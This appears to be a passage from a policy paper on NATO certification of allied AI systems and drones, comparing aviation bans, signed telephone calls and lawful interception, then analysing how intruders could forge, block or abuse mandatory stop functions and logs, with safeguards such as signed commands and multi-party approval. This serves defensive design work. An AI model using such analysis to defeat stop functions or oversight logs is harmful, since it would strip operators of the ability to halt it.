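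Individual states and the EU have that power within their own airspace. The American regulator, the FAA, puts each country it assesses in Category 1 if the country's regulator meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023, although it is one of the busiest foreign markets for American airlines. ICAO published a concern about Thailand in June 2015 and withdrew it in October 2017, but the FAA kept the country in Category 2 from December 2015 until April 2025.

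The EU goes further and bans airlines. Its June 2025 list named 169, of which 142 were from 17 states whose regulators it judged inadequate. A well-run airline can therefore lose its European routes because of its government's failings. This is harsh, but it gives the airline a strong reason to press its government for better inspectors. The EU can also make exceptions. It banned Angola's airlines as a group but let the national carrier, TAAG, back in.

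Allies could treat national AI testers in the same way. If one country's testers repeatedly passed systems that ignored stop commands, the others would stop accepting any of that country's certificates until the testing improved. A maker there could still qualify by having its system tested in another country.

States are less willing to exclude a powerful state. The United States kept its two-hour cockpit voice recorders for years after ICAO moved to 25 hours, and no country banned American airlines over it.

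### Signed telephone calls

Telephone companies face a problem closer to that of connected AI systems, because a computer must decide in a moment whether to believe a message from a stranger. A caller's equipment can insert almost any number as the caller ID, so a fraudster can appear to be calling from the victim's bank. The United States' answer is a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The IETF wrote STIR, which defines the signed token, and the North American telephone industry wrote SHAKEN, which defines how carriers use it. A call goes through these steps:

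1. The caller's provider decides how much it can vouch for. It gives level A if it knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number, B if it knows only the customer, and C if it knows only where the call entered its network.
2. It writes a short token with both telephone numbers, the time and the level, and signs it with its private key.
3. The token travels with the message that sets up the call, along with a link to the provider's certificate. Only approved authorities can issue these certificates.
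4. The receiving provider fetches the certificate and checks the signature, the numbers and the time, so that nobody can reuse an old token.
5. The receiving provider uses the result, usually with other signs of fraud, to decide whether to connect, label or block the call.

Carriers do not block a call just because it has no signature, and they could hardly start doing so yet. The largest American providers had to start signing calls by 30 June 2021, but in 2025 only about 40% of calls still had a signature when they arrived, according to figures that the software company TransNexus collects from its customers' networks. A rule like the one browsers apply to certificates would have blocked most calls, including calls from real banks.

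Older networks account for much of the gap. The token needs a network that uses internet protocols, and the circuit-switched equipment still in service has nowhere to put it. A single old link anywhere along the route removes the signature for good. If a call crosses four links and each preserves the token 80% of the time, independently, the share that arrive signed is:

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

The law exempted the older networks while the industry looked for a solution. In April 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed ending that exemption and requiring a method that works on those networks, such as sending the token separately over the internet. Allied systems could have the same problem if a stop order or a data restriction passes through one old military gateway.

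A valid signature also doesn't show that the caller is honest, because a fraudster who rents a real number from a careless provider can get level A. But it does identify the provider that vouched for the call, so the FCC knows whom to pursue.

#### Refusing a carrier's traffic

The FCC's strongest tool is its Robocall Mitigation Database. Every provider must file a statement there certifying how far it has adopted STIR/SHAKEN and what it does to prevent illegal calls. Since 28 September 2021, carriers have had to refuse calls that come directly from unlisted providers. When the FCC removes a provider, other carriers must stop accepting its calls, and it can't return without the FCC's permission.

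The FCC used this power sparingly at first. In December 2024 it warned 2,411 providers that their filings were deficient, and in August 2025 it removed more than 1,200. The removals were less significant than their number suggests, because the main fault was inadequate paperwork and many of the companies probably carried little traffic. A provider with an adequate filing and bad practices could stay on the list. Still, the removals show that a regulator can exclude hundreds of companies without disrupting the telephone system.

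The carriers that refuse the calls only look up a name, so they don't have to judge anyone. NATO could keep a similar list of AI systems that have passed their tests, and each ally's gateway could check it before accepting a connection. If inspectors found a fault after a system had joined, NATO could remove the system from the list, and the gateways would then refuse it. The list would need to record test results, because a list based on declarations would have the same weakness as the FCC's.

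### Who pays for a refusal

Exclusion is easiest when the party that refuses loses little by it.

| Case | Who refuses | What the excluded party loses | What the refusing party loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | Other carriers, on the FCC's order | Nearly all its business | A little traffic |
| Airlines | The state or bloc they want to fly to | Routes and reputation | Some flights, trade and tourism |
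| Allied AI systems | Another ally or a NATO commander | Shared data and a say in the operation | Sensors, weapons and possibly an ally's troops |

A customer of an excluded telephone company can switch to another within days, and a traveller can usually find another airline. But an alliance that disconnects its only radar on a stretch of coast leaves a gap in its own defences. The gap can also endanger people who had no part in the decision, such as soldiers from a third country who relied on that radar.

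Exclusion is also harder in NATO because the alliance decides by consensus, so the ally facing exclusion could block it. The FCC, by contrast, can remove a company without its consent. CEPA, a Washington research institute, suggests giving NATO's two Strategic Commands more power to hold allies to agreed standards. A commander who could refuse a system based on a published test would at least not need 32 governments to agree each time. Aviation's approach needs even less agreement, because each state controls its own airspace.

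But whoever decides which systems may connect could use that power for purposes other than safety. ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* (2026) warns that allies who adopt American standards and software for command systems can't be sure Washington won't abuse the power this gives it. It cites the US suspension of intelligence and military assistance to Ukraine in March 2025. An ally excluded for a missing stop function might suspect the real reason was a trade dispute, or a rival's wish to sell it a new drone. ECFR wants an independent multinational authority to handle certification. This seems the best protection, provided the authority also publishes its reasons for failing a system.

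### Connecting anyway in a crisis

The obvious objection is that allies would abandon all of this on the first day of a war. An alliance under attack will connect whatever systems its members bring. Every ally knows this, so the threat of exclusion will not persuade any of them to spend money beforehand on complying with a safety clause.

In 2009, the commander of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan complained that his troops "cannot communicate effectively and share information", as Myriounis quotes him, and that the gaps put lives at risk. A commander in that position wants more connections. A US officer told AFCEA, an association for military communications, that planners of later networks wanted partners to be able to join "within weeks as opposed to months and months". That schedule leaves little time to repair a drone that fails its stop test.

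The reply is that commanders are not limited to full connection or none. Suppose that connecting a drone without a working stop function is worth 10 units to the alliance in ordinary times, and that the expected harm is 14. Receiving only the drone's video is worth 6, with an expected harm of 1. A crisis multiplies the value of either connection by m. If the only choice is all or nothing, the commander will connect the drone fully once:

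10m > 14, or m > 1.4

If the commander can also choose video alone, full connection is the better choice only when:

10m − 14 > 6m − 1, or m > 3.25

The numbers are invented, but the effect holds whenever partial access keeps much of the value and removes most of the harm. A moderate crisis no longer justifies connecting the defective system fully, though a desperate one still does. The harm probably also grows in a crisis, because there are more friendly aircraft the drone could hit, and this strengthens the case for partial access.

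Aviation already grades access in this way. Airlines from Category 2 countries keep the flights they have, and the EU lets North Korea's Air Koryo fly there only with its Tupolev Tu-204s. Telephone regulation requires carriers to let through 911 calls even from providers they otherwise refuse.

Deni and colleagues describe NATO's rough scale of interoperability. At level 0, forces are not interoperable. At level 1, they work in the same area but avoid interfering with each other. At level 2, they can operate together without prohibitive barriers, and at level 3, they share networks and procedures. Deni and colleagues point out that the highest level is sometimes unnecessary, for example in disaster relief. A unit whose AI systems fail a safety test could drop from level 3 to level 1 and still defend its own section of the front.

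Technology for finer grades of connection is also arriving. According to AFCEA, an allied specification called ACP 240 shows how to move protection from the network to the data itself, so that a partner can be on the network without seeing everything on it. *Data Centric Security and Federated Mission Networking*, by Isode, a company that sells military messaging software, describes servers that block a message before it reaches the partner, and linked chat rooms in which each nation can keep talking internally if the link between them breaks.

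The right grade depends on which safety property is missing:

- A system that keeps no logs can supply information for a person to check, but should not trigger an action by another system.
- A system that can't be stopped can send data, but should not fly in shared airspace or control weapons.
- A system that ignores agreed limits can receive tasks through a gateway that enforces the limits for it, if the limits are ones a gateway can check.

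Partial access has its own dangers. Video from a drone that reports its position wrongly can send another ally's shell into the wrong street, even though the drone was never connected to a weapon. Staff may also get around a restriction by reading coordinates over the telephone, which leaves no machine-readable record. A government whose forces get only level 1 access may feel that it is sharing the risks of the war without being a full participant.

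Some commanders will still grant a waiver and connect the defective system fully, and sometimes they will be right. The alliance can limit the damage by deciding in peacetime who may sign a waiver, and by making each one expire after, say, 30 days unless the same officer renews it. An ally that expects its waiver to lapse has a reason to repair the system during the war. If waivers renew automatically, a fault the alliance accepted in an emergency could remain on the network for years.

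## Security risks of mandatory access and stop functions

A system that passes its tests and joins an allied network has a stop function and logs that outsiders can reach. If every system must offer these to authorised outsiders, an intruder can look for them in every system too, and can learn what to look for from the published standard.

A uniform standard also lets one flaw affect many systems at once. Suppose the alliance flies 100 drones, 20 from each of five makers. Each maker writes its own stop function, and each function has a 2% chance per year of containing a flaw that an intruder finds. The intruder can stop some of the drones in about 10% of years, but all of them in about one year in 300 million (0.02⁵). If all five makers use the same code, the intruder succeeds in 2% of years but can then stop all 100. Either way, the intruder can stop an average of two drones a year. But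 an air force can probably cope with losing 20 drones, whereas losing all 100 on the day of an attack could decide the battle.

Allies can reduce this danger by standardising the stop message and letting each maker write its own code, so that a coding error affects only one maker's drones. A flaw in the design of the message would still affect every maker's drones. But five makers together can afford to test shared code more thoroughly than any one of them could test its own.

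### Lawful interception

Telephone networks have the longest experience of a mandatory access function. In lawful interception, a telephone company copies a suspect's calls for the police or an intelligence service, usually under a court order. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) sets out what the American law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), requires. A carrier's equipment must be able to:

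- intercept a customer's communications;
- supply the available data on who called whom;
- deliver both to the government;
- do so unobtrusively, while protecting communications that the order does not cover.

CALEA does not let the police dictate how a carrier designs its equipment. A carrier complies if it follows a published standard from an industry association or standards body. In 2005 the FCC extended the law to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary phone network.

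Congress imposed the duty to support interception, industry engineers worked out the details, and a carrier that bought standard equipment had to do little else to show that it complied. European and international standards bodies also publish interception standards, and nearly all public telephone networks now have this function. So standards can spread an oversight function, although here a law required carriers to adopt it. An alliance that relied on the benefits of connecting would give its members a weaker incentive to adopt one.

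### The wiretapping of Greek officials

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed hidden software in the exchanges of Vodafone Greece and began tapping about 100 phones. The targets included the prime minister, the ministers of defence and foreign affairs, senior naval staff and an employee of the US embassy, according to Prevelakis and Spinellis in *The Athens Affair*.

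The intruders used interception functions that were already in Vodafone's network. An upgrade in early 2003 had installed interception code from Ericsson, the exchanges' maker, although Vodafone had not bought the interception option. Vodafone lacked the companion system in which staff normally enter each authorised request, so it had no list of requests for an auditor to compare with the taps actually running. A tap without a matching request is a strong sign of abuse. Greece's decree on procedures for lawful interception took effect only on 10 March 2005, after Vodafone had found the intruders' software.

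The taps ran for months. In January 2005 the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving, which led Ericsson to investigate. By then much of the evidence was gone or soon would be. The exchanges kept their transaction logs for only five days. During the investigation, Vodafone upgraded two servers and wiped their access logs. It also destroyed the visitors' books for the relevant period when their six-month retention period ran out. (Six months is also the EU AI Act's minimum for keeping logs.)

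The day after technicians isolated the software, Vodafone's chief executive ordered them to remove it. Prevelakis and Spinellis think disabling it almost certainly alerted the intruders and deprived investigators of the chance to trace the phones receiving the calls. But their timeline shows no calls from those phones after 4 March, three days before the isolation, so the intruders may already have known. A stop can still destroy evidence or warn an intruder, so a standard stop function should at least leave the logs intact.

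The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. Nobody had identified the intruders when *The Athens Affair* appeared in 2007. Spinellis reports in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, a blog post from the same month, that the security researcher Matt Blaze saw the case as evidence that built-in interception interfaces invite abuse. Steven Bellovin, another security researcher, agreed but also stressed logging and process.

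Bellovin's point is the more useful one for an alliance that has already decided to require a stop function. A company that sells one product to every ally may deliver the function to a country that never asked for it and has no procedure for using it. The standard should therefore require the function itself to record every use on a separate computer, so that an intruder who controls the system cannot also edit the record.

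### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. Chinese officials deny the allegations, according to the security association ASIS. *'Salt Typhoon' hacking campaign spreads across the globe* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the group's campaign began in 2019 and became public in autumn 2024. It reached nine American telecommunications companies, and by August 2025 the FBI counted at least 200 American organisations and 80 countries among its targets, according to the Daily Herald's *FBI warns Chinese hacking campaign has expanded, reaching 80 countries*.

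The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, said that stolen directives helped the hackers work out whom the United States suspected of spying.

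Sources disagree about whether CALEA made the intrusions possible. EPIC, an American privacy group, says the hackers succeeded by exploiting the system that the law had required carriers to build. The FCC says they used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Both could be partly right if the hackers broke in through ordinary flaws and then went looking for the interception systems. As of January 2025, the government had not disclosed the hackers' methods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025). Fortune (2024) reported that officials thought the hackers wanted broad access to Americans' information, beyond the systems used for court orders.

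The public evidence is therefore stronger that the hackers targeted the interception systems than that they got in through them. Removing the systems might not have kept the hackers out, but they would have found less. In Greece, by contrast, the intruders used the interception function itself, so that case is better evidence for the objection.

#### Changes in American policy

In January 2025, the FCC ruled that CALEA requires carriers to protect their networks against unlawful interception by anyone. It said carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic precautions, such as changing default passwords and requiring more than a password to log in. It added that failing to fix known flaws would also appear to breach the duty.

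In November 2025 the FCC, under new leadership, withdrew the ruling. It argued that a law about enabling lawful wiretaps in one part of a network did not authorise rules for managing all of it. It preferred the carriers' own commitments to repair flaws faster, tighten access and share more information about threats. Some carriers have other security duties under federal and state law, but the decision leaves much of the protection around the mandatory access function voluntary. An allied standard would repeat the problem if it required a stop function (MUST) but only recommended (SHOULD) securing the computers that can trigger it.

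The FBI also took the unusual step of recommending end-to-end encrypted messaging over ordinary texts, according to EPIC. This encryption stops intruders in a carrier's network from reading messages, but it also stops the carrier from reading them to comply with a court order.

### SS7 and trust between members

Telephone networks also exchange instructions, for example to find a customer who is travelling abroad and connect a call. Many use Signalling System No. 7 (SS7) for this, which engineers designed in the 1970s and 1980s for a fairly small group of telephone companies that trusted one another. Many more companies now have access, but SS7 has no built-in way to authenticate the sender of an instruction, so the receiving network cannot use the protocol itself to confirm that the sender is entitled to give it.

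The consequences have been public for over a decade. According to EPIC, someone with access to SS7 may be able to locate a phone, disrupt its service, block its texts or listen to its calls. Upgrading a network does not fully solve the problem, because a phone on a newer network may still fall back on SS7 for calls and texts (EPIC, 2024). SS7's successor, Diameter, also has flaws. In 2024 a CISA official told the FCC that people were exploiting both protocols to track phones in the United States and intercept messages, according to IT Brew's *CISA official warns US telecom networks are vulnerable to spying* (2024).

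*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a report, commissioned by CISA in 2022, that had already found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks. CISA withheld the report for four years, and EPIC published it in November 2026 after a lawsuit. Senator Ron Wyden argued that earlier publication would have given Congress time to require security standards that would have prevented Salt Typhoon. That is uncertain, because former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to enter the networks. Repairing SS7 alone would probably not have stopped them.

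An alliance network could make the same mistake if it accepted a stop command because it came from another member. Suppose each of NATO's 32 members has a 2% chance per year that an intruder takes over a computer able to send such commands. If the chances are independent, at least one member has an intruder in nearly half of all years:

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48

If every system accepts stop commands from every member, an intruder who breaches one country can stop the whole alliance's systems, however secure the other 31 countries are. Each system should therefore check the sender's identity and permission for every command, even on a network that only allies can join. The country code in NATO's drone messages cannot prove who sent them, because any sender could insert another country's code.

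A partner can also leave an alliance while its equipment stays in place. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* that a congressional inquiry found three Chinese state-owned telecoms companies still had equipment, data-centre space and network ties in the United States despite government action against them. An alliance needs permissions that expire unless renewed, because it may otherwise forget to withdraw a former partner's access.

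### False stops, blocked stops and leaked logs

An intruder could use a common stop function to halt a system that should keep working, or prevent a genuine stop. An intruder who reached the logs could copy them. These attacks differ in when they do the most harm and whether the owner can recover.

| Attack | When it does most harm | When the owner notices | Whether the owner can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
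| False stop | During an enemy attack | Usually at once | Often, by restarting the system, unless it has crashed |
| Blocked stop | When a system is already doing harm | When a stop order has no effect | The system can perhaps be stopped another way, but the harm remains |
| Leaked logs | While the sources and methods in them are still in use | Possibly never | No, because the intruder keeps the copy |

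The harm from a false stop depends heavily on the system. Halting a supply-planning agent for ten minutes is a nuisance, but a ship may sink if its defensive guns stop for that long. Average peacetime failure rates understate the danger because ordinary faults happen at random, mostly on quiet days, whereas an enemy who has broken in would save a false stop for the day of an attack.

Blocking a stop command is often easier than forging one, because a jammer does not need a key. Blocking does little harm while the system behaves properly, and if the system misbehaves, a good rule for what it does when it loses contact limits the harm. The worst case is an intruder who takes over both a drone's mission software and its stop function, because the owner then has no working command to stop the drone.

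A recent breach at the FBI shows that a leaked log can expose the targets of surveillance. In February 2026 the bureau began investigating unusual activity in an unclassified system that held records of whom its surveillance targets had contacted. The intruders exposed targets' phone numbers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). A foreign service could use the numbers to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching, even though the system did not hold the content of calls. A link to China was suspected but not confirmed. The intruders had exploited the infrastructure of an internet provider's vendor, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), so the weakness was partly outside the bureau.

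Log access can therefore be slow and restrictive. A cleared investigator loses little by waiting a day for a record, but copying a log cannot be undone. An alliance could do without a standard log-access port by using the hashes, receipts and on-site reading already proposed for logs. Stop commands cannot be delayed by a day, so their safeguards have to work faster.

### Safeguards and what they cost

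#### Signed commands

Every stop command can carry a digital signature that covers the sender, the system it is meant for, the time, and a number the sender never reuses. The receiving system then rejects a forged command or a copy of an old one. Checking the signature adds only milliseconds.

Signed stop commands require key management, which can fail. If a key has expired or somebody has loaded the wrong one, the system will reject a genuine stop command. Armed forces already know this problem from identification friend or foe systems. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado had not loaded one set of codes. A signature also proves only that the sender had the key, so an intruder who controls an authorised control station can send false stop commands with valid signatures.

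#### Approval by two parties

Requiring a second person to approve protects against a single stolen key, but that person may be unreachable. Suppose each approver is available 95% of the time, and an intruder has a 1% chance per year of stealing any one approver's key. If all of these chances are independent, the results are:

| Approval needed | Genuine stops blocked | Yearly chance that an intruder can send a false stop |
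|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 1% |
| Both of two people | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three people | 0.7% | 0.03% |

Requiring two people to approve a stop makes false stops much less likely but nearly doubles the share of genuine stops that fail. Requiring approval from any two of three people does better on both measures than relying on one person, but the advantage shrinks if the approvers share a weakness. One jammer could cut off all three, and one flaw in their shared software could expose all three keys. The approvers should therefore work in different places and, if possible, use different equipment.

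Waiting for a second signature also takes time, and a drone close to the wrong target may strike before the signature arrives. Allies could require one signature for actions that are easy to reverse, such as making a drone circle or pausing a planning agent, and two for ending a flight. Blocking weapon release would usually count as easy to reverse and need one signature, but blocking a ship's defensive guns should need two.

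#### Limited scope

Allies could build two limits into the key itself. It would authorize only landing commands over the ally's own territory, the narrow approval suggested earlier, and would work on at most five systems an hour. An intruder who stole the key could then ground five drones in the first hour instead of 100, and the owner would have time to cancel the key.

The same limit slows the response to a real emergency. If a faulty update affects 60 drones at once, an ally limited to stopping five an hour needs 12 hours to stop them all. The limit could rise when more allies sign the command, though collecting their signatures would use up some of the time saved.

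#### Local confirmation

A system can also require someone on site to confirm a stop command before it takes effect. For example, an officer on a ship could check the radar before an allied cease-fire order stops the ship's guns. To stop the guns, a remote intruder would then have to deceive the officer too.

However, local confirmation lets the owner's crew veto a stop command, even when the ally sends it because the crew is firing at the wrong aircraft. Local confirmation is also impossible on a drone with nobody aboard, unless a separate on-board computer does the checking.

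People on site can also stop a system without a command channel. In 2024 T-Mobile's cybersecurity chief and three colleagues expelled Chinese hackers by cutting the cable of a compromised system at a data centre near Seattle, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). A remote intruder cannot forge or block this kind of stop. But the team had to search for suspicious activity for months before it knew which system to disconnect, and someone had to be in the building to do it. For AI agents that run in a data centre, a physical disconnect is a good backup to the standard stop command.

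### The risk of having no common stop

A system without a common stop function can still be vulnerable to intruders. Many drones and AI services already have remote channels for maintenance and updates, and an intruder who controls those channels can often disable the system. Such channels may get less outside testing than a published function would. Leaving out a common stop also means that an ally that sees another's drone heading for its troops has to telephone the owner, who may not answer in time.

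The two risks can go into one comparison. Let g be the number of times a year that an ally needs to stop another's system and the owner cannot or will not do it in time. Let b be the share of those stops that fail even with a common function, and B the average harm when a needed stop does not happen. Let f be the yearly chance of a successful false stop, and F its harm. Ignoring the cost of building it, a common function reduces total harm when:

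g(1 − b)B > fF

With two such emergencies a year and one approver, as in the table above, b is 5% and f is 1%. The function is worth having unless a false stop does more than 190 times the harm of a missed stop. A false stop that grounds 100 drones during an attack could exceed that. Requiring any two of three approvers raises the threshold to more than 6,000 times, and limiting each key to five systems an hour lowers F. On these invented figures, it is fairly easy to justify a narrow and well-protected stop function, but not one that lets any single member stop everything.

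The real values are unknown and cannot be determined from the telephone cases. Those cases show that intruders seek out access functions, but not how often the functions are abused, because some abuse goes undetected. The Greek taps were discovered only because the intruders made a mistake.

Allies could estimate g by recording each time in exercises and operations that a commander wanted to stop an ally's system and could not. They could estimate b by ordering stops at random moments, with and without jamming. Estimating f is much harder. Teams of professional hackers could spend several months trying to produce a false stop, but their success rate would not translate neatly into the chance that a hostile intelligence service succeeds in a given year.

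A direct comparison would avoid some of these estimates. In a large exercise, organisers could give the common stop function to a randomly chosen half of the units and leave the rest with national controls. The same opposing team would attack both halves, while umpires introduced faults that required a stop and counted the simulated losses. The organisers should repeat this with different attackers and tighter limits on the stop function. If units with the function still lost more to false stops than they saved through genuine ones, the allies would have good reason to leave it out of the standard.
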